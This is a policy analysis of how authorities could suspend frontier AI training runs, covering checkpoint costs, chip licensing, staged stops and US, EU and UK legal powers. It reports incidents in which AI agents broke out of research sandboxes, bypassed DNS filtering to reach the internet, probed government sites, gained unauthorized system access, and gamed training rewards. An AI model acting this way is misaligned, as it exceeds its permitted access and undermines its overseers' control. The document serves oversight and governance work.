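If the run saves a checkpoint every hour, an abrupt stop destroys half an hour of work on average, worth $100,000. Saving a checkpoint every 19 minutes reduces the average loss to about $32,000. But leaving the compute idle for two weeks costs about $67 million, more than 600 times the average loss with hourly checkpoints.

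The length of a suspension therefore matters far more than how abruptly it begins. Shortening the review by a day saves the developer $4.8 million, as much as avoiding 48 abrupt stops. An authority with limited staff should assign them to deciding quickly whether training can resume, and should not let the developer delay a stop for hours to preserve all of its training progress.

The $67 million figure may be too low, because it leaves out the value of reaching the market before a competitor. It may also be too high, since idle chips use less electricity and the developer may find other uses for them.

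### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted large parts of their training in 2026 and later resumed it, which is good evidence that a training program can survive a long stop. Because the companies ordered these pauses themselves, the pauses do not show that a developer would obey an outsider.

Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. RL usually comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text and other data.

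On July 20, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down a service that its training depended on, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On August 28, it restarted a large RL run that it had held back for longer, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), but it was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1.

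After its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments, the settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks over the summer. By August 31 it had resumed most of its RL, while some environments were awaiting human review, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

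OpenAI's next pause followed an incident on September 20. An agent that wasn't supposed to have live internet access found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which looks up internet addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The delay came partly from confusion over whether the run should have stopped. Since a company that controls its own chips can take that long, an outside party should rehearse a shutdown before relying on it.

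OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any use of those models with tools. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced this hours after disclosing other incidents on Friday, September 25. RL training resumed on October 1. OpenAI called this an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Counting back 11 days from October 1 leads to the incident itself, so the wider pause may have been shorter.

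While training was paused, OpenAI had agents attack its research systems, and the agents found ways to escape and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses before it resumed training. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately reported flaws in its internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An outside authority would need to decide in advance who checks such repairs, because every day of checking adds to the cost of the pause.

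### Choosing how long a license lasts

Longer licenses delay a suspension, while shorter ones need more renewals, any of which can fail.

Suppose a run lasts 90 days, the whole cluster renews its licenses together, and each renewal succeeds 99.9% of the time. The chance that every renewal succeeds is 0.999 multiplied by itself once for each renewal:

| License term | Longest wait for the run to stop | Renewals in 90 days | Chance of missing at least one |
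|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 7 days | 13 | 1.3% |
| One day | 24 hours | 90 | 9% |
| One hour | 1 hour | 2,160 | 88% |

The 88% chance of at least one missed renewal matters little if each failure is fixed quickly. With hourly licenses, the run would miss about two renewals in 90 days. If each miss idled the cluster for an hour, the total cost would be about $430,000, or 0.1% of what the run costs. A single three-day failure would cost $14.4 million. An authority should therefore worry more about how quickly the system can be repaired than about how often renewals fail.

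A 99.9% renewal success rate is much harder to achieve for a whole cluster than for one chip. If each of 100,000 chips renewed separately and succeeded 99.9% of the time, about 100 chips would fail in each round of renewals. Since the chips work in step, the run would stall each time. For the whole cluster to renew successfully 99.9% of the time, each chip could fail only about once in 100 million renewals.

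Retries help a great deal with brief faults. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, three attempts would all fail only once in a billion renewals. But if the issuer's server is down, a second attempt a minute later will fail too. If nine in ten failures are brief faults that a retry fixes, and the tenth is the start of a longer outage, retries cut the chance of a missed renewal from 0.1% to 0.01%.

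A grace period lets chips continue for a fixed time after a license runs out. Suppose it lasts six hours and only one outage in ten lasts longer than that:

| Arrangement | Longest wait for the run to stop | Chance of at least one false stop in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly, one attempt | 1 hour | 88% |
| Hourly, with retries | About 1 hour | 19% |
| Hourly, with retries and six hours' grace | About 7 hours | 2% |
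| Daily, one attempt | 24 hours | 9% |
| Daily, with retries | About 24 hours | 0.9% |

Hourly licenses with retries and a grace period look better than daily licenses with one attempt, because they let the authority stop the run sooner and cause fewer false stops. Retries barely delay a suspension, but a grace period delays it more. The authority could send a signed refusal that ends the grace period at once, but this relies on the developer to pass it on. A dishonest developer could block the refusal and train for six more hours.

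### Restarts and lost allowances

Chips with Petrie's security blocks lose their allowance at every restart. Servers in a large cluster restart often, so the cluster would need many more licenses than scheduled.

If each interruption on the 100,000-chip cluster required an operator to restart one server, there would be 29 restarts a day and about 2,600 in 90 days. Even if licenses lasted a week, each restarted server would need a new one, so the run would require more license requests than the 2,160 renewals on an hourly schedule. If each request succeeded 99.9% of the time, the chance of at least one failure would be about 92%.

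Each of these failures affects only one server, and a spare can replace it. But the spare has to be already switched on and licensed, because a spare that was off has no allowance either. If 2% of the cluster's 12,500 servers were licensed spares, they would last nearly nine days during an outage at the issuer, provided their own licenses lasted that long. With no spares, the run would stop at the next server failure, after about 50 minutes on average, even with weekly licenses.

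Petrie's earlier firmware design would let a chip store several licenses and use the next one after a restart, even if the network was down. The chip would still lose whatever remained on the old license. To keep it, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite but its owner can't. Storing licenses on the chip would also make it easier for the owner to stockpile them.

Another option is for a hardware security module (HSM) at the site to license restarted servers. The chips would have to accept its signing key, and the authority would cap the number of licenses the HSM could issue each day. Each replacement license should allow only as much work as the chip had left before it restarted. Otherwise the owner could switch chips off and on to extend a run.

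### When a run needs approval

The simplest arrangement is to approve a run once, before it starts. The run then doesn't depend on a network link or a key holder for the next three months. But the authority has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, and the training plan may change.

Training can change a lot within a few months, as Anthropic's did in 2026. In February, the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model had learned to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April, it stopped all changes to its RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. A regulator that had approved this training in January would have approved many tasks that Anthropic later withdrew.

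Requiring approval at compute milestones lets the authority examine the model during training. Suppose a run needs 10²⁶ operations over 90 days and the authority reviews the model after every 10²⁵ operations, or about every nine days. There would be nine reviews before the run ends. If each takes two days and the chips sit idle, the reviews add 18 days and cost about $86 million on the 100,000-chip cluster.

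The developer could instead keep training during each review, up to a fixed margin past the milestone. Two days of training takes about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, so a margin of 2.5 × 10²⁴ would usually avoid any waiting. If the authority then refused, the developer would have overrun the milestone by at most 2.5% of the whole run. That overrun is reasonable if the authority expects problems to develop slowly, but less so at the last milestones of a model that might already be dangerous.

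Work that a developer discards also complicates the count. After a three-day rollback, the chips have done three days of operations that don't contribute to the current model. A limit meant to restrict the model's abilities could leave those operations out, but the developer would have to show that it had discarded the results. Counting everything and allowing a small margin for rollbacks would be simpler.

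Both companies paused in the summer because of break-ins by their own models, not because a run had reached a compute milestone. A milestone system would therefore also need a rule for emergencies, such as a duty to report serious incidents within hours and a power to review the run immediately.

Continuous renewal lets the authority suspend a training run on any day, but it also makes the run depend on the renewal system throughout. Since most renewals would be automatic, this arrangement is more useful for enforcing a decision to suspend a run than for making that decision.

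### Stopping in stages

An authority that can only switch a run on or off may hesitate to act on weak evidence. With a graded stop, it can begin with a cheaper restriction. The costs below are for the 100,000-chip cluster:

| Stage | What the developer can still do | Direct cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| No expansion | Continue the run, but add no chips and start no larger run | None for the current run |
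| Throttling to 20% speed | Continue at a fifth of the normal rate | $3.8 million |
| Checkpoint and hold | Keep the saved model, and test it if the authority allows | $4.8 million if the chips are idle |
| Power off | Nothing until the power returns | $4.8 million, plus lost work and the restart |

A ban on expansion causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. The authority should cap the total number of licensed chips rather than refuse every new request, because it still has to license replacements for broken servers. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run but continued smaller training under stricter controls.

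Throttling is a poor long-term compromise. At 20% speed, the developer loses four-fifths as much training progress as it would under a full hold, yet the model continues to improve. A run with 30 days left would finish in 150 days. Throttling makes more sense for a few hours, while the authority checks a report or waits for the developer to answer.

For most suspensions, the authority should have the developer save a checkpoint and then pause the run. Cutting the power makes sense only if the developer refuses to stop, because it erases any work done after the last checkpoint and can disturb the grid.

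The stages could also begin automatically when a license expires. Suppose the chips run at full speed for the first six hours, at 20% for the next 18, and then halt. The training run would complete less than ten hours' worth of full-speed work that day. Unlike an immediate halt, this schedule gives staff a day to repair a broken connection. An authority worried about the next few hours of training would need a shorter schedule.

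### Who keeps the checkpoint

The developer can resume training elsewhere if it has the only copy of the checkpoint, but if only the authority has a copy, the developer has to trust the authority not to lose or duplicate it. A reasonable compromise is to store encrypted copies with the provider and a neutral keeper, and to require both the developer and the authority to approve decryption. The developer's work would then survive if the provider went out of business or lost its own access to chips.

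Customers of smaller providers face that risk. In November 2026 the US added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, to a list of companies subject to export restrictions. The Independent Singapore's *Megaspeed customers may restore AI services within minutes* (2026) considers what would happen if Megaspeed's customers lost access. A run that stopped on day six might have to resume from day four, if that was the latest checkpoint the customer could open. Moving the training data could take hours or days, and another provider might not have enough chips free.

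Resuming a run faithfully requires slightly more than the weights and optimizer state. *MoFa* notes that a full checkpoint also includes the seeds of the random number generators. The keeper should also store the run's position in the training data and the software version, because a developer may have updated its systems by the time a long suspension ends.

The latest checkpoint may also be the wrong one to resume from. Anthropic went back three days to remove an unwanted behavior from its model. Silent hardware errors are another reason to go back. On the 32,000-chip job, engineers sometimes spent days tracing numerical errors to a faulty server, and a developer may not trust checkpoints saved during that time. If each checkpoint takes 14 terabytes, keeping one a day for two weeks takes 196 terabytes, which is very little storage for a cluster of this size.

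Sometimes a developer won't resume training. OpenAI, for example, said it would not continue training the model involved in the September incident. The keeper should still hold the model's checkpoints until investigators have finished with them.

### Changing keys during a run

Over several months a key holder may resign, or someone may suspect that a key has leaked. The developer then has to change the key that protects the checkpoints, and it can do so without stopping the run:

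1. The key holder creates a new outside key but keeps the old one working.
2. The training software encrypts its next checkpoint with a new data key, and the new outside key wraps that data key.
3. A spare server loads the checkpoint to confirm that the new key works.
4. The storage system re-encrypts the older checkpoints that the developer may still need. At 10 gigabytes a second, a 14-terabyte checkpoint takes about 23 minutes.
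5. The key holder disables the old key, waits for at least two weeks, and then destroys it.

Rewrapping the old data keys would be faster than step 4, but any stolen copies of those keys would still work. The wait in step 5 protects against a mistake. If Anthropic had skipped step 4 and destroyed the old key after one day, it could not have gone back three days.

If the public key for verifying chip licenses is wired into the chips, and the authority suspects during a training run that its private key has been stolen, it must either accept the risk of forged licenses or replace the chips. Building a second, unused public key into the chips from the start would let the authority switch to it, as long as the matching private key was stored separately from the first.

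### Other work on the suspended chips

An order that stops one training run can leave the chips free for other work, so much less computing time is lost. OpenAI has published figures on its chip use when it restricted one class of models. On August 7 it tightened security for Astra, a model it thought might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the allocation of chips to RL for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

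These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in this analysis, and that total use fell by only about 2%. If a suspended developer could redirect its chips equally well, a two-week suspension on the 100,000-chip cluster would leave about $10 million of computing unused instead of $67 million. This optimistically assumes that the other work is worth as much as the suspended run.

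If the authority is worried about one model, allowing other work on the chips also makes the developer less likely to resist. An authority that wants less training overall would have to limit the total work done on the chips, or at least prohibit any large training run.

The developer may also try to rebuild the suspended model under another name. To prevent this, the authority could allow only jobs below a set size and cap their total compute so that the developer can't combine them.

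Some work on the suspended model should probably continue. Between July 20 and August 6, OpenAI used most of its compute for Astra-class RL to test its safety and security improvements. If an order banned all use of a model, the developer could not run the tests that might justify lifting the suspension. The order could instead let the developer load the checkpoint on a small, isolated cluster for tests the authority has approved, but forbid saving changes to the weights.

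## What governments can order

These mechanisms are of little use unless someone has the legal authority to order a stop. Governments already have several powers over chips and AI models, but most are meant for exports or finished products, and few mention training.

| Power | Status | Reaches a training run? | Reaches a finished model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order under export controls | Used in June 2026 | Not directly | Yes |
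| US rule on remote access to chips | In effect since November 19, 2026 | Yes, for companies from China and certain other countries | Yes, if it runs on the same rented chips |
| US export restrictions on a named provider | Used in November 2026 | Slowly, by cutting off supplies | Slowly, by cutting off supplies |
| Article 93 of the EU's AI Act | In force but untested | Probably not before the model's release | Yes, within the EU |
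| US AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Doubtful | Yes |
| UK shutdown clause | Proposed | Yes, by closing the data center | Yes |

### The June order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department had received a report of a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find security weaknesses in critical infrastructure, according to Hengesbaugh in *Thought for the week*. Anthropic disputed the danger but disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, while it challenged the order. The government later withdrew the order.

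Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, had not seen the order when he wrote, but he expected it to rest at least partly on the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules on exporting sensitive goods and technology. Under those rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, known as a deemed export. Anthropic would therefore have had to check users' nationality in America as well as abroad, which it couldn't do in real time.

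The order is weak evidence that a government can suspend training. It required Anthropic to withdraw two products but did not restrict the company's computing power. Under the reported terms, Anthropic could still have used the chips left idle to train its next model. The order worked because Anthropic chose to obey at once and argue later, which a developer in another country might not do.

A similar order could affect training indirectly. If the government treated the weights of a partly trained model as controlled technology, the developer's foreign employees could lose access to them, and the developer might not be able to send checkpoints to a data center abroad. A company with many foreign researchers might have to pause the run. But the department has since removed the export-control category for model weights, according to an analysis in the National Law Review (2026). The category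 was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework that the department stopped enforcing in 2025 and rescinded in November 2026. The government would now need another basis for such an order.

### The rule on remote access to chips

The same November rule also gave the department a power that covers training compute. Export controls had long applied to chip shipments, but a Chinese company could avoid them by renting chips in a third country and using them over the internet. The department released the rule on November 16 as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. It took effect on November 19, and the department is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

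The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes, including China. A supplier needs a license to provide advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will give such a company access, directly or through an intermediary, to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

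A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. A combined score of 12 million is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or roughly 330 of the newer B200s.

This is a low limit for frontier training. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, and would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶. The new rule is narrower than the country-wide ban that Heim and Egan advised against, but it affects much smaller projects than their proposed threshold would have.

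The limit applies to the computing power a data center makes available to the company, so a very large site could still rent the company a few hundred chips without a license. Data centers that share computing resources or workloads count as one. This rule should catch a company that trains one model across several sites at once, but it might not catch a company that runs one job after another at unrelated providers.

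The rule does not distinguish between training a model and serving it to users. The only type of work it excludes is commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest videos or products. The access must be used only for that work, and a party relying on the exclusion must notify the department.

### How the rule could stop a run

Chips already installed abroad may need a new authorization if their owner starts using them to provide restricted access. If the service began before the rule was published, the data center has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

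Suppose a data center in Malaysia has rented 2,000 H100s to a company based in Shenzhen since 2025. The chips' combined score is about 32 million, well above the limit. The department reviews the application case by case. If it refuses, or has not decided by the deadline, the data center must end the service or cut it to about 760 chips.

The 90 days also give the customer plenty of warning. At 40% of peak speed, those 2,000 chips could complete another 6 × 10²⁴ operations before the deadline, and the customer could copy its checkpoints elsewhere. That delay may be acceptable in a rule meant to limit a rival country's access to computing over several years, but it would be far too long for a training run that might itself be dangerous.

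The provider still has to carry out the suspension, and the department relies on chip suppliers to pressure the provider. Exporters have to warn buyers about the rule and keep records of how the data center checks its customers' ownership. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. A provider therefore has a strong reason to cooperate if it wants next year's chips, but less reason if it already has all the chips it needs.

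The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports listing the product, quantity, destination and users. These reports could help start a chip registry, although they would cover only part of the world's supply.

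A Chinese company needs a license if it uses enough chips, regardless of whether its model is dangerous. An American developer can train even a dangerous model without triggering the rule.

### Whether the statute allows it

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control the export and reexport of items, and their transfer within a foreign country. That may not cover renting out a computer, because when a customer in Shenzhen logs in to a chip in Malaysia, the chip doesn't move and its owner doesn't change. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that the service of providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to add remote access to the statute, which suggests that many members thought the existing law didn't clearly cover it.

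The rule partly avoids this problem by controlling the chips according to how the data center will use them, rather than controlling the service directly. The statute counts a change in an item's end use or end user as a transfer, even if the item stays where it is. The department can therefore argue that a data center makes a transfer when it starts renting its chips to a restricted company.

That argument is strongest for chips that haven't shipped yet, because the government can attach conditions before they leave. It is weaker for a data center that bought its chips years ago and has rented them to Chinese customers ever since. The owner can argue that it is still the chips' user, that its customers buy only a service, and that it has changed nothing. If a court agreed, the rule would lose much of its power over existing chips but could still restrict new shipments.

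### The listing of Megaspeed

The United States put the Singapore-based provider Megaspeed under export restrictions on November 23, four days after the remote-access rule took effect.

Restrictions of this kind normally require suppliers to get a license before they send the listed company controlled chips, parts or software. They do not order anyone to switch off the chips the company already has. A training run on those chips could continue until the company ran out of spare parts or needed an update it couldn't get. A shortage of parts probably wouldn't interrupt a run of a few weeks.

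A listing is also less selective than the remote-access rule, which singles out customers by where they are based. A listing weakens the provider and so affects all its customers. A developer with no connection to China could lose its computing capacity because of something its provider did. Customers may leave early for that reason, and their departure could interrupt more training than the shortage of parts would.

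### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

Unlike the remote-access rule, the European Union's power applies to models from any country, but only in connection with the European market.

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model (the company that puts it on the market, usually its developer) comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. It may first hold talks with the company, and can make any commitments the company offers legally binding.

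The Commission can fine a company that refuses such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. These enforcement powers have applied since August 2, 2026.

Article 93 probably doesn't allow the Commission to halt a new model's training. A company can't withdraw or recall a model it has never released, and the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The exclusion applies even if the chips are in Europe.

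The Commission may still know about a run before it ends, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations. Its July 2025 guidelines also count a model's life from the start of its main pretraining run, so someone who wanted earlier intervention could argue that the developer's duty to manage systemic risks starts then too. Even if that argument succeeded, the clearest remedies in Article 93 would still concern access to the market.

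The Commission has a better case if a developer continues to train a model that it already sells in Europe. If the new training made the model more dangerous, the Commission might request a pause to reduce the risk. The developer could reply that Article 93 lets it choose to withdraw the model instead, and then continue training for customers elsewhere.

That choice is realistic, because companies already release some models later in Europe or not at all. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation, although companies may also delay releases for commercial reasons. Losing European customers would be expensive for most frontier developers, so the threat of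 losing them could still persuade a company to pause. The threat would be least effective against a government project or a company that intended to use the model only internally.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

In the United States, Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), House bill H.R. 9917, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security explicit power to shut down AI systems, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

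A company would have to meet three conditions before the bill applied to it:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, priced at US cloud rates, or a system that incorporates one.
- It offers that technology to third parties, for example through a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

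The bill would not cover a company that only rents out chips, even if its customer was training the largest model in the world. It also would not cover a developer that had spent $2 billion on its first model but not yet sold access to it. Companies that offer their systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt too.

These limits could change, because the Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. In each update, the Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses and the need to cover work that could advance dangerous capabilities, such as those relevant to cyberattacks or biological weapons. A future Secretary might use an update to include developers that had not yet released a product, though a company would probably challenge a definition so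 far from the original one.

### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of incident is unintended behavior by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. Other kinds require no minimum harm, including interfering with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, hiding a capability or action from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

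That last definition is broad enough to include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission or obtains unauthorized access to its own weights. A minor malfunction might also qualify, but the order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Without this exception, companies would have a reason to avoid tests that might reveal bad behavior. But it could exclude some of the most serious incidents. Miller notes in *Cyber security* that OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in was part of a structured test. The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. A clearer bill would say that the exception ends when a system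 affects anyone outside the test.

The bill also lets the Secretary issue emergency orders only after an incident has occurred. The Secretary couldn't stop a model just because test results suggested that it would soon be able to carry out a major cyberattack. The bill does tell the Secretary to consider requiring companies to prepare milder measures, such as slowing a system down, for use when there is a credible risk.

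A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is slow for an emergency power. In that time, a 90-day training run would complete another sixth of its work.

### Whether the bill reaches training

The bill lists four actions that companies must be technically able to take, and an emergency order may include any of them:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
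- shut the technology down.

Training is not on the list. The bill's heading refers to "deployment-corrections", and most of its duties concern products people already use. A developer ordered to stop serving a model could reasonably claim it was free to keep training the next one.

The government could still argue that an order can reach a model in training. The bill says an order "may include" the listed actions, so the list may not be complete. Its definition of covered technology doesn't require a system to be on sale, as long as the company qualifies through its other products. An unreleased model that had already used $100 million of compute might therefore count. Someone could also read "shut down such technology" to include the training process.

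These arguments are most convincing if the model in training caused the incident, and much weaker if it is a successor that played no part. An agent that escaped during reinforcement learning would have no users, so ending users' access would achieve nothing, and stopping the run might be the only proportionate response. The bill also mentions throttling a system's "compute allocation", but only among the measures the Secretary should consider when writing the rules for companies. Congress could settle the question by adding "suspend further training" to the list.

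The bill handles reversibility better than California's vetoed SB 1047, which did not require cluster operators to save a customer's work. A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of its activity), notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would have to verify compliance through an audit, the system's own data, an inspection or another forensic review. If an order did stop a training run, though, the weights alone would not be a full checkpoint.

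### Penalties that could outweigh the cost of stopping

A company that violated the emergency provisions could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. The limit for other violations would be $2 million a day. The Secretary would have to give notice and hold a hearing before imposing either penalty, and would have to consider how serious the violation was and whether the company had acted in good faith.

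Under the higher penalty, a developer that ignored an order for two weeks could owe $280 million, about four times the cost of leaving the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example idle for that long. That should be enough to influence a company that considers only the direct costs, but one that expected to earn billions by releasing its model two weeks earlier might still decide to pay.

The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to step in. For a determined developer, a court order would probably matter more than the fine, because executives who disobey a court can be held in contempt. (The company's right to appeal belongs to the next section.)

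### Britain's proposal to shut down data centers

The British proposal, unlike the American bill, mentions training. It began as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centers under the UK's rules for essential services. In Sobel (2026), *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, a Labour member of Parliament proposed letting ministers order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven other MPs from several parties supported it, as did the campaign group Control AI, but the government did not endorse it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

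The Commons debated the bill on June 16, 2026. The bill reached the House of Lords without Sobel's clause, where three peers, led by the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, proposed a revised version of the clause. That version appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which covers amendments up to August 26.

The peers' clause would not create the power directly. It would let the government make regulations that gave a minister the power, so Parliament would have to pass the bill and ministers would then have to write the regulations. A minister could order a shutdown only with reasonable grounds to believe that:

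1. something has compromised the security or operation of an important network or information system;
2. the use or operation of an AI system caused or contributed to this;
3. the result is a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

The peers made an important change for training by also covering AI systems "operating from data centres". Sobel's version applied only if the AI system that caused the emergency was available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. If an unreleased agent escaped during training at a British data center and disabled part of the electricity grid, Sobel's clause might not apply because the agent had no outside users, but a minister could act under the peers' version.

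Neither version would let a minister stop a run just because the model might become dangerous. Control AI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, told his followers that the amendment would also help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. The text only partly supports this, because it requires that some system has already been compromised. Ministers who learned of a secret project that had not yet harmed anyone would need a different power to stop it.

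### How a British shutdown would work

The clause would require operators of data centers used to train, deploy or run AI to install the equipment needed to comply, give the minister a secure communication channel, and hold regular emergency exercises. An outside party needs these preparations for any suspension that a provider carries out. After a shutdown, operators would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before resuming.

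Governments could also let officials close premises and turn off systems themselves if the officials reasonably believed that an operator was breaking the rules or about to. The state would then not depend on the company's staff, although it would need its own people who could shut down the site's backup power.

Failing to meet the requirements would be a crime. The peers' version specifies up to two years in prison, whereas Sobel's sets no maximum. (The peers seem to have added this penalty without renumbering the references that follow, so the paragraph on notifying the operator now refers to the penalty instead of the shutdown powers. Parliament would need to correct that.)

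Shutting down a data center to suspend training would also interrupt service to its other customers, which might include hospitals or banks. The clause has no requirement that the operator save a checkpoint first and no rule on who looks after the model during the shutdown. The regulations could add both.

The bill generally covers data centers with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for its own computing, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. At the power use per chip of Meta's 150-megawatt cluster, 1 megawatt supports about 550 chips. The thresholds would therefore cover any site capable of frontier training, but not every small site in a training run spread across many locations.

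Geography is a bigger limit. Smith says Britain has no developer of general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese developers. A British minister could close a British data center, but most of the training runs that might worry the government take place abroad. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the related criticism that British companies also need to rely less on foreign technology.

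### Other amendments and the bill's present status

Two other proposals in the Lords would have regulated models rather than data centers. One, from Clement-Jones, would have let the government's AI Security Institute set safety standards, inspect frontier systems, and require a company to suspend the "provision or deployment" of a system that failed to meet the standards. The other, led by Baroness Kidron, would have required the institute to approve certain AI products before their release in the UK. Companies would have had to show that their products couldn't, for example, evade shutdown or acquire computing resources in ways that put systems at risk. Neither proposal explicitly includes a power to stop training. A developer whose product was refused approval could train it further and try again.

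The government resisted the shutdown amendment, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", Mondaq reports. That is fair for systems hosted abroad, but it does not address the narrower case for closing a site in Britain. The bill would also let ministers give directions to regulated companies when national security is at risk. The government may think this is enough, but a general power would not by itself ensure that data centers had the equipment, secure channels and practice to shut down quickly.

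In October the government moved somewhat closer to the peers' position. The minister for AI told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on the developers to manage the risks (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and said he would consider changes to the bill. A week later the government proposed its own amendment to help it find out how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Further regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

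Accounts differ on how far this amendment goes. Smith, who criticizes it, says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalize those that refused. Miller, the chief technology officer of an AI security company, describes a narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He thinks this power is too weak because companies would still not have to report near misses. When an MP asked for an example of an incident the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

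Neither Smith nor Miller describes a power to halt a training run. Knowing more about the systems and companies involved could still help officials make a later suspension faster and more accurate. At the end of November 2026, the government still planned to pass the bill, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The government has resisted the shutdown clause, so ministers are unlikely to get that power through this bill.

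## Rights, contracts and liability when compute is cut off

A compute provider rarely needs a government order to cut off a customer, because its contract usually allows it. If the provider made the decision itself, the customer can sue it for breach of contract. If a government ordered the cutoff, the customer may have a claim against the government but not the provider. A developer therefore needs to know who decided to stop its run. In the Lawfare article *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, Chavez (2026) proposes that US officials state which legal power they are using when they cut off an ally, so that nobody can present the cutoff as the provider's own decision.

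### What standard contracts allow

AWS (2026) and Microsoft both publish terms for customers who haven't negotiated their own. The Microsoft agreement dates from March 2019 but was still on the company's website in September 2026.

| | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | Security risk, harm to AWS's systems or other customers, legal liability, suspected fraud, serious breach, non-payment, insolvency | Protecting customer data, an unanswered infringement claim, non-payment, any breach of the terms |
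| Notice | AWS can suspend as soon as it gives notice | Notice in advance, unless Microsoft reasonably believes it must act at once |
| Extent | Some or all services | The minimum necessary, for as long as the reason lasts |
| Stored data | 30 days to retrieve it after an ordinary termination, but no such promise after one for cause or at a government's request | Microsoft may delete it if the customer hasn't fixed the problem within 60 days |
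| Limit on damages | 12 months' payments, with nothing for lost profits, lost content or unavailable services | 12 months' payments, with nothing for lost profits or interrupted business |

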